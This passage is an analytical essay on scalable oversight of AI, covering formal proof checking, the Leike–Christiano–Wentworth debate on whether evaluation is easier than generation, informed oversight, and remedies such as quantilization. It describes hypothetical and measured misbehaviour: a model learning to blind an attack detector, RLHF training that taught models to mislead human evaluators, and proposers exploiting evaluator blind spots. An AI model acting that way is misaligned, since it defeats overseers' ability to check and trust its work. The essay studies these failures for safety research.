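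Some of the informal papers were so hard to understand that readers could not begin checking them for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those that OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He knew the problem well and had as much time as he wanted. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters much the same about some of the papers he had seen. These are anecdotes, and the papers varied widely in quality, but the readers were experts, and a checker with 15 minutes would presumably do worse.

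Lean checks the steps of a proof, but as Collas points out, no machine certifies that the formal statement matches what the author meant. One of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from triangles, edges and points. The Lean version leaves out this requirement, as LeanReviewBench notes and OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Such an omission can make a theorem stronger or weaker. For example, dropping the word "odd" strengthens a theorem that every odd number has some property, but weakens a theorem that at least one odd number has it.

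Careful people make such mistakes quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised the statements of 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed them. They then ran several AI audits:

| Result of the audits | Papers (of 50) |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formalisation | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

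After human review, 22 per cent of the statements were wrong. In the seven papers with missing assumptions, the published theorem was false as written, although most of the omissions were trivial and an expert would have filled them in without noticing. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has accepted 511 corrections of this type, or about 14 for every 100 statements. By 2 October, an automated prover had produced accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. For these theorems, generating proofs by machine was apparently no longer the main difficulty, but stating exactly what each theorem claims still took repeated checking.

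The statements are at least much shorter than the proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites Kallel and El Louadi, who argue from another release of AI-written results that people have to audit only a small fraction of what the kernel has checked. Software can narrow the job further. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an unfinished proof run, so a project may look complete when its central theorem hasn't been proved. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary code to trace these placeholders, and a language model only to compare the formal statement with the paper. The model may misjudge how faithful a statement is, but it can't make the tool report an unproved result as proved.

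Even the amount of code is a poor guide to what someone has proved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the October release, lists one group of results that had hundreds of files of Lean code for companion results but, in the original classification, none for the headline result.

The formal proof may also differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

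Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because the code uses a different convergent series and needs derivatives up to order m + 5. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this result concerns the worst case, and ordinary papers may be far from it.

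According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, an evaluator could accept the theorem with confidence while knowing very little about the paper. This matters when people want the argument itself, because mathematicians who study the paper for its ideas would be studying an argument that Lean hasn't verified.

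Formalisation therefore gives a fairly clear answer for mathematics. Someone has to understand what the theorem claims, which may mean learning its concepts, but doesn't have to understand the proof's strategy or how the model found it. This applies to an informal argument only if someone can turn it into a formal one or show that it matches one.

### An argument with something missing

Most arguments that people would want a strong model to make have no formal version. Suppose a city has 1,000 road junctions, each with an average of two crashes a year, although the number in any one year varies by chance. After the first year, the city installs speed cameras at every junction that had five or more. A year later, a proposer argues:

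1. The junctions with cameras had averaged 5.4 crashes in the year before installation.
2. They averaged 2.0 in the year after.
3. Traffic, weather and road layouts hardly changed.
4. So the cameras prevented about 63 per cent of the crashes.

The first three claims are true, and the cameras had no effect. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, about 53 of the 1,000 junctions will have five or more crashes in a given year by chance alone. Those junctions will average about 5.4 crashes that year and go back to an average of two the next, with or without cameras. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

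The conclusion depends on the fall having no other explanation. A conscientious checker will look for one, but she will probably think of traffic and weather, which the argument has already covered. She needs to realize that a group chosen for its bad year will usually look better the year after. Rebuilding the proposer's insight won't give her this idea, because it isn't in the argument and the proposer may not have had it either.

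She doesn't have to discover the insight herself, because a critic can explain it in two sentences and suggest looking up the same junctions in the year before the bad one. If they averaged about two crashes then as well, the fall after the cameras went in looks like chance. She can follow this in a few minutes, much as a stranger can follow Euler's argument about bridges. But if no critic thinks of it, every checker will pass every claim, and giving the checkers more time won't necessarily help.

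Lean could confirm that going from 5.4 to 2.0 is a fall of 63 per cent. It could derive the conclusion about cameras only with the further assumption that nothing else caused the fall, and a person would have to decide whether to grant that assumption.

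## Whether oversight needs only evaluation

Judging the speed-camera argument properly required the idea of regression to the mean, which wasn't in the argument. This is a problem for the claim that oversight needs only evaluation, because someone had to come up with that idea.

The claim that oversight needs only evaluation rests on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", as Leike, then at OpenAI, put it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he used it to argue that models could do most alignment research while people concentrated on judging the results. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging work than their employees spend doing it, and if those judgements contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be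 close to random.

Leike's best-measured example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when the organisers had two committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same kind of experiment as evidence that peer review is weak, because about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

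Both readings fit the data. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77 per cent is better than chance, but not hugely. If they disagree about 23 per cent of the papers, each accepts 11.5 per cent that the other rejects, nearly half of the 25 per cent it accepts. Twelve hours of reviewing therefore gives a real but noisy signal about which papers are better. It is much weaker evidence of whether they are correct, since NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line.

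Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify, and therefore easy to train a model on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem.

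A Sudoku meets the first four, but a transit plan meets hardly any of them, because people disagree about what makes a plan good and need weeks to study one. Some tasks reverse Leike's principle. Wei's example is a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. But writing the key requires solving the problem, and writing the tests requires thinking of what might go wrong. In both cases, evaluation is quick because someone has already done some generation.

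### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people find the principle convincing because they think of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and for those problems checking is indeed easier than solving. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

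Even a short program can be too hard for a checker to evaluate. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It takes about ten lines to write, but nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

Christiano replied that the person writing a program can choose an easy one, while Wentworth's verifier has to handle every program. He compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. You can easily make one twelve inches tall, but if someone brings you a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you need precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall" to check it. This doesn't make it hard to supervise people who build piles of sand, because you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if someone hands you the program about even numbers, you can ask for another.

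Wentworth answered that borderline cases aren't the main problem. A verifier has to be right about whatever she receives, and an adversary can look for the cases that will fool her. (A proposer trained on her verdicts may find such cases without anyone intending it.) He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure.

Christiano agreed that hidden vulnerabilities are hard to find, but said that a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with disguised malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for cases where a correct report is hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. Christiano suggested looking for them in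 areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in.

Breaking in is a good way to test a reported flaw in software, but many arguments have no equivalent test. The dispute over Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 is close to the case Christiano asked for, because it continued even after two leading experts named the faulty step. It's unusual, though, and nobody has shown that reported flaws are often this hard to confirm.

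### Flaws that buyers don't look for

Wentworth also argues from everyday objects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He predicts that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them.

One of his examples, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner rated 4.7 out of 5, with a single hose to the window. It takes air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Warm outside air then leaks in to replace the air it has blown out. A buyer who stands in front of it feels a cool breeze and may never think about the leak.

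Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI systems to miss serious flaws, as buyers of products do, because they won't know what to pay attention to. He is even more pessimistic about HCH, where everyone in the tree delegates to others and the difficulty recurs at every level. But his estimate of how many products have serious hidden flaws is a guess, and he acknowledges that testing it would be expensive. One commenter had the opposite impression, that research into popular products mostly reveals clever design choices a buyer wouldn't have noticed.

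Another commenter, who shares Christiano's view, objected that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that verification is easy, when the claim at issue was that verification is easier than generation. Hidden flaws in a keyboard are evidence against the first claim. They would count against the second only if making a better keyboard were easier than noticing what is wrong with the existing one. Christiano likewise told Wentworth that what matters is whether verification is hard relative to generation.

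The claim that evaluation is easier than generation is enough to justify buying a keyboard, or using a model to write a first draft, but it isn't enough for safety. Suppose a company could write a program itself in 1,000 hours, or inspect a model's version in ten hours and catch 70 per cent of dangerous flaws. Inspection would take a hundredth of the time, but three in ten dangerous flaws would still get through. Leike himself gives the example of nutritional supplements, which people can't test without laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor ones.

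### Rejecting whatever nobody can check

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting only what she can check. For example, she could accept only programs without loops or recursion (where a program calls itself). These always halt, so she would never accept one that runs forever. Similarly, many websites make users write in a simpler format than HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless. Leike recommends the same policy for AI research, saying that people have to discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate.

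The rule about loops also rejects nearly every useful program. The overseer could relax it to allow loops that run a fixed number of times, but it would still reject some programs that halt. By Turing's theorem, no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every program that halts and reject every program that runs forever.

As with Mochizuki's proof, the ideas lost are the ones a proposer was supposed to contribute. If Ramanujan's only support for a formula is that it came to him, the evaluator has to reject it, even if it's right. Christiano similarly argued that an overseer who rejects any action that is good for reasons she doesn't understand will miss some of the best ones. Amplification may eventually let her understand them, but by then the model may be capable of more sophisticated actions that she doesn't understand yet.

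The policy also protects only against candidates that the overseer knows she can't check. The program about even numbers looks suspicious once someone asks whether it halts. But Kempe's readers thought they had checked his proof, and people who give an air conditioner five stars think they know how well it works.

### What each part of the job requires

Oversight includes several jobs, and evaluation is enough for only some of them. Suppose a city is overseeing a model that designs transit systems.

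If the city has two plans and wants the better one, evaluation is usually enough. Officials can compare the costs and journey times without thinking of a third plan. They are most likely to choose wrongly when the plans are about equally good, and then the mistake does little harm. But they can make a serious mistake if the plans differ in something nobody examines. The better of the two plans may also still be unacceptable.

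Certifying a plan as safe requires a judgement about everything that could go wrong, such as a flood at the main depot or two lines failing on the same morning. Unless the proposer can supply a full proof of safety, somebody has to invent the tests. The city could ask a critic for problems, fix them and ask again until the critic finds nothing more, but that doesn't prove the plan is safe. Suppose one plan in five contains a serious flaw and the critic finds 70 per cent of such flaws without raising false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 20 per cent to 7 per cent:

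0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

A second, independent critic would bring the figure down to about 2 per cent. If a second critic always misses the same flaws as the first, the figure stays at 7 per cent.

Noticing a missing option requires generation. Officials can study two rail plans for months without anyone realizing that buses would be better. Once someone suggests buses, comparing them with rail is evaluation. The officials can ask other models for alternatives, but even if they judge every suggestion correctly, they won't know whether a better one is missing.

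Evaluators also have to generate the questions they ask, and Wentworth thinks most of the difficulty in many fields lies there. Someone who hires a programmer can see whether the program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. A model could suggest useful questions, as William_S proposed, and people can often recognise a good question when they hear it. But the evaluation looks just as complete if nobody asks that question.

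Somebody has to forecast the number of passengers in ten years' time, because the plan doesn't contain it. The proposer can supply the forecast with its reasons, and the city can check how well the same model predicted passenger numbers elsewhere. That check helps if the city resembles those places. Waiting for the outcome may not show whether the proposer's work was good, either. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When it fails, a worker who made one small component may not know whether his part caused the failure.

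The officials who make the final decision could therefore limit themselves to evaluation, but only if someone else generates the tests, alternatives, questions and forecasts, so oversight as a whole still needs generation. If models do that work, the officials depend on how well those models have searched. Leike said in his talk that knowing when to trust an assistant is a core unsolved problem, because assistants soon have to do tasks that people can't evaluate directly.

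### Overseers who know less than the proposer

How hard a proposal is to verify also depends on what the proposer provides. An evaluator who receives only the product of two enormous primes, as with RSA-2048, would generally have to find the factors to confirm that there are exactly two. If she also receives the primes, she can check that their product matches the number and quickly test that each is prime.

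Informed oversight requires the proposer's relevant knowledge to reach the evaluator. In Christiano's original example, a model makes art for an overseer who wants original work. If the model copies an obscure painting, she would have to compare its picture with all existing art to find the source. If she could find out what the model had drawn on, she would need only one comparison.

In a later exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano used the example of an AI system that protects him from attack. He can't observe directly whether he was attacked, so he gives a high reward when it looks as if he wasn't. Suppose a company's network faces 100 attacks, and its detector reports 80 per cent of those that succeed. The model can make one of three changes:

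| Change | Attacks that succeed | Attacks reported | Overseer understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard patch | 30 | 24 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar new configuration | 5 | 4 | No |
| Change that blinds the detector | 100 | 0 | No |

If the overseer rewards a low number of reports, the model learns to blind the detector, so she loses safety. If she rewards only changes that she understands, it learns to install the standard patch. That is safe, but six times as many attacks succeed as under the new configuration. She loses competitiveness, because a system trained without this restriction may find the better defence. An overseer who knew what the two unfamiliar changes do could reward the new configuration and still reject the change that blinds the detector.

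Iterated amplification is meant to give the overseer this knowledge by building her assistants from the proposer. Many copies of a model working together should have at least as much information as one copy, and the overseer can ask them what a change is for. But a model may use information that never appears in its answers. Researchers can look for such information by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish good answers from flawed ones. Leike argues that if a simple function of the model's internal activity reveals that an answer is flawed, training the discriminator should find that function.

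In OpenAI's critique experiments, models could detect some flaws that they didn't point out. Leike was surprised by how small this gap was, and OpenAI had trouble finding a clean example of it in other tasks, but he was worried that it didn't shrink as models got bigger. These results are from 2022 and used fairly easy tasks, where models could have less information that people lacked.

Informed oversight also takes more computation. Christiano said that an overseer who needs ten times as much computation as the proposer has to evaluate fewer than one in ten of the proposer's actions to keep the overhead manageable. Dai thought a deeper difficulty was that people themselves often do things only because similar things have worked before. Someone whose imperfect detector missed an attack might conclude that the defence had worked and keep using it. Christiano accepted that this way of reasoning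 is too useful to give up and that it brings back the same risk.

### How people judge research

Research is a hard test of the claim, because people disagree about what good research is and can't always wait to see whether it works. Christiano thinks evaluation is easier than generation there too. In theoretical computer science, he says, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It was also far easier to see that general relativity explained the known observations than to invent it.

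Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution, so research by people would be in trouble too. But people also judge a colleague's work using evidence besides the work itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about the reputations of the people who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

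The two kinds of evidence often work together. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work, but may not have similar evidence about a model. Their evaluation could therefore be good enough for research by people but not for research by AI.

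Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In some work, they only need to check whether a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, has improved. What he calls normal science, including biology and physics, requires harder judgements about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists can run more experiments or check the mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, people mostly have to judge an argument by thinking about it, and they have agreed much less often.

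Alignment research includes all of these. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, and suggests that models doing experiments could improve the methods people use to judge the conceptual part. For example, researchers might train a model on physics problems they can mark, test it on slightly harder ones they can also mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. This could fail if the model behaves differently on problems nobody can mark, and Carlsmith says it doesn't work if the model is deliberately misleading the researchers.

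One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought Carlsmith underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. If so, experiments give less protection than he hopes, because someone can run an experiment perfectly and still use it to answer a badly framed question.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that even well-meaning AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new system is safe. Part of the problem is that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see what it does, so people have to decide how much weaker evidence tells them about it and how far separate pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses.

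Suppose a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about one time in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could pass all five as often as one time in five. Every report might describe its own test accurately, so someone checking the reports one by one would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, somebody has to think of the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that recursive reward modelling and debate have no good answer to this problem, and it seems just as serious for an evaluator that splits a safety case into small questions.

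### Two research projects by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents could do open-ended research by giving them the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One paper was about the structure and control of personas in language models, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a NeurIPS submission.

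The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors found some minor results interesting but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside the tables model and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The reviewers needed only evaluation to see that the conclusion didn't follow. Somebody would have had to think of another signal and try it to find out whether the conclusion was false.

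The agents also had AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For the tables paper, it pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't rule out every signal. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

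Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as a gap between generating research and verifying it, which gives some support to Leike's principle. The reviews were better than the papers, and a reliable reviewer could provide a training signal. But criticism alone didn't lead the agents to a better idea. The reviews also listed the most serious problems alongside many small ones, so the agents treated all of them as about equally important. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

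This is only weak evidence about evaluators who couldn't do the research themselves. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions and had found their own answers, so they knew what to look for. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, but the evidence still covers only two questions. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as one that could recognise good research.

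## When training searches for answers the evaluator wrongly accepts

The reviewers of those two AI-written papers each judged one finished paper. In a training run, an evaluator may give millions of verdicts, and the program keeps making high-scoring answers more likely. Wei Dai asked William_S what happens if M2, the amplified evaluator, would give some bad answer a high score. If training goes on long enough, M1 will eventually produce that answer, the update will make it more probable, and M1 may end up giving it most of the time. William_S agreed and thought his search-and-imitate update had the same problem.

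This could happen if Ramanujan's problem had a fourth candidate answer, D, that is wrong but that M2 scores at 0.95, slightly above the 0.9 it gives C, the continued fraction. If M1 outputs D once in a million samples, someone who audits M2 on 10,000 of M1's answers has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing D, so M2 looks reliable. But a run of three million samples has a 95 per cent chance of including D. Each draw of D raises its logit by 0.95, while a draw of C raises C's by 0.89. With unlimited computation, both of William_S's updates would converge on D.

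D is rare, so a proposer may not find it in a short training run, just as M1 may not find a rare insight, and the run may show no sign of trouble. But anything that helps a proposer explore further for new ideas also makes it more likely to find answers like D. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that agents had trained successfully on learned rewards in Atari games and simulated movement. Dai suspected that they succeeded because the experiments used limited computation, and thought it unsafe to assume that the success would last.

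### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

An evaluator's error rate doesn't measure how much training can exploit its errors. Suppose two evaluators each pass 2 per cent of wrong answers. One makes its mistakes at random, so any wrong answer has a 2 per cent chance of passing each time. If a pass earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training favours correct answers.

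The other evaluator always passes one particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up 2 per cent of wrong answers, and rejects all other wrong answers. That kind always earns 1, the same as a correct answer. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, it starts out about twice as common as correct answers, so the REINFORCE rule increases it about twice as fast. A majority vote over several runs of this evaluator wouldn't help, because every run passes that kind of answer.

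Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, studied amplification with an overseer that sometimes fails. He adapted the code that Christiano and colleagues had used for their algorithmic puzzles, made the overseer fail at a set rate, and trained a very small model on easy versions of the shuffle puzzle. The model became more reliable than the overseer, probably because occasional errors don't form a pattern worth learning. Möhn called this result encouraging but said most of his other results only confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of his own mistakes. He had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, where a proposer could learn to find the failures. He left alignment research in 2020, and his published reports cover only supervised training.

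### How many accepted answers are correct

Suppose one candidate in 100 is correct, and the evaluator accepts every correct candidate and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About a third of the accepted answers are correct, although the evaluator judged 98 per cent of the candidates correctly. This happens even without training, for instance in a program that keeps sampling until the evaluator accepts an answer.

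Now suppose that training makes the kind of wrong answer that always passes more common, until it makes up 20 per cent of the wrong answers. The evaluator hasn't changed, but it now passes 1,980 wrong candidates along with the 100 correct ones. In general, if a share r of candidates is correct and the evaluator passes a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

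r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × f).

| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates that pass | All candidates that pass | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 2% | 3% | 34% |
| Training finds the weakness | 1% | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| Training also improves the proposer | 10% | 20% | 28% | 36% |

The last row is more hopeful because training also makes correct answers more common, as it may well do in practice. The proposer becomes ten times as likely to be right, but an accepted answer is hardly more trustworthy than before. The pass rate rises sharply in both of the last two rows, so the trainers can't use it to tell them apart.

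The rise from 2 to 20 per cent is invented, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured increases of about that size in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming problems, but did not make the models better at either task. The people worked alone and under time pressure, so a decomposed evaluator with AI assistance might do better.

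### A search that nobody intends

Dai pointed out that reading a proposer's reasoning may not reveal any search for weaknesses in the evaluator, because the proposer may not be searching. It could be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw. Training would have found the flaw by keeping whatever scored well, without the proposer planning to exploit it.

Another researcher replied that training changes a model gradually. The amplified version of an earlier model could inspect each new one, and if it found a problem, the trainers could retrain from the last acceptable version. The inspector could also reject any model it was unsure about. Dai doubted that future training methods would always be gradual, since people sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and jump straight to the end. He also asked what "look for any attacks" would involve, and the other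 researcher said this was still a very open question.

Training by imitation puts less pressure on a proposer to find the evaluator's weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from the research organisation FAR AI, rates how likely a main system is to exploit the helper model that supervises it. It gives recursive reward modelling and debate a high incentive and a high overall risk. It gives imitative amplification a low incentive and a medium risk, even though it rates the system's ability to exploit the helper as high. These ratings are subjective, but they fit a model that only copies answers the tree has written. William_S's "imitation" update searches for the answer with the best score before imitating it, so the ratings don't fit that method.

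Dai wondered whether imitation's problems might be easier to solve than this one. Christiano had moved away from imitation because a model will eventually be unable to copy its amplified version exactly. He also thought switching back wouldn't remove the need for a secure evaluator, because a competitive system has to search many possible actions for the best-rated one during use as well as training. Dai thought search during use was likely to be safer, since the overseer can decide in each case how many candidates to test and which to avoid generating, while the training process applies whatever limits its designers chose in advance.

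### Checking more and accepting less

William_S hoped that M2 could spend more computation on each new answer as the number of samples grows. Suppose each extra check independently lets through one wrong answer in ten. To keep the total chance of ever accepting a wrong answer below 1 per cent, the evaluator could use three checks on the first sample and slowly increase the number to only about 15 by the millionth.

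The calculation depends on the checks being independent, and training will favour answers for which they aren't. William_S stated the assumption that, for any answer that fools M2, some finite amount of computation is enough for M2 to reject it from then on. If D relies on a misconception that every copy of M1 shares, or on a flaw that no one can locate, more computation may never be enough.

His other hope was that M2 could avoid accepting bad answers by rejecting many plausible ones. In the second row of the table, suppose a stricter rule rejects half of the correct answers but cuts the share of wrong answers that pass from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A third of the accepted answers are then correct again. This assumes that bad answers look more doubtful to M2 than good ones do, and training against M2's scores undermines that assumption. D scores higher than the continued fraction, so raising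 the pass mark rejects the continued fraction first. William_S said that both hopes had "IOU status", meaning that somebody still had to show that they worked.

Several models can also be used to decide what is doubtful. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes combining models so that they output only what their probability distributions have in common. If the models would never give the same answer, the system always abstains. The method offers guarantees about safety and how often it abstains if more than half of the models are good. Copies of M1 can't provide that majority, because they have the same weaknesses. The method would also tend to discard an idea that only one model could have, which makes it a poor fit for a proposer meant to supply Ramanujan's insights.

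### Staying close to human demonstrations

William_S worried about drift from human demonstrations, and Christiano mentioned limiting it by capping the KL divergence between the new model and one trained to imitate people. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the imitation model.

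An answer that the imitating model gives once in a million samples can become the new model's answer half the time at a KL divergence of about 6.2. A limit on the divergence can't block an exploit like D without also blocking an equally rare insight, so this remedy works best when good ideas are already much more common in the demonstrations than answers that fool the evaluator.

Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what people would probably do, and picks at random from the top few per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of picking from the base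 distribution directly. For a 0.01-quantilizer, both limits rise to 100 times.

With M1's original probabilities as the base distribution, the four answers to Ramanujan's problem give these results:

| How the system chooses | Chance of C, the continued fraction | Chance of D, wrong but top-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from M1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Samples from the top tenth | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
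| Samples from the top hundredth | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always takes the highest score | 0% | 100% |

The 0.01-quantilizer does extremely well here because M1 is 10,000 times as likely to produce C as D. If M1 gave C the same one-in-a-million chance as D, the same quantilizer would output C and D once each in 10,000 samples, and the repaired routine, B, the rest of the time.

Quantilization limits rare answers more strictly than a cap on KL divergence does. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 6.2 from the base samples from roughly the top 1/500 of answers, so it gives D at most once in 2,000 samples on average. A model limited only to a KL divergence of 6.2 could give D half the time.

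The guarantee requires more than a good set of demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses how a quantilizer does when its score differs from what people actually want. Suppose that the score overstates the true value of human demonstrations by at most k on average, and never understates the value of any answer by more than c. A quantilizer that samples from the top share q then satisfies

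expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

When scores range from 0 to 1, k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, an evaluator that never undervalues an answer (c = 0) gives a score at most 0.1 above the true value. If it can undervalue answers by up to 0.01, that limit rises to 1.09, which is wider than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Undervalued answers can cancel out badly overvalued ones in the average, so the average no longer limits how overvalued an answer can be. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a decomposed evaluator that often rejects good arguments.

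Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each, the score only partly matched what the designer wanted. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score, but they did better than plain imitation only with the robot. In the pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the theory leaves out two sources of error. The quantilizers learned from a limited sample of demonstrations, and they only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow. A reply in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

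MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for iterated amplification because it repeats its training step many times. If the trainers distil a 0.1-quantilizer and use the result as the base distribution for the next round, the upper limit on any answer's probability grows tenfold each round. After six rounds, an answer that started with a one in a million chance of being chosen could become certain. Keeping the original human demonstrations as the base prevents this, but then the proposer can't build on what it learned in earlier rounds. Dai also expected quantilization to make a system less competitive, since it gives up the best plans along with the most dangerous ones.

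### Repairing the evaluator

Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification, which aims to turn a model into one whose weaknesses are several times harder to find. Trainers would distil the result and repeat the process. If every round made a weakness ten times harder to find, six rounds would make it a million times harder, perhaps too hard for the training process. To achieve each round's improvement, Christiano proposed an extreme form of decomposition, in which no single worker sees enough of an input to be misled by it.

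He acknowledged that this would remove only weaknesses that came from the human, and would leave any that the learning process introduced. Dai worried more about the decomposition itself, because splitting a task into subtasks resembles programming, and people make mistakes when they program. The false proof about the plane, which separate checkers could all accept, illustrates how such a mistake could look.

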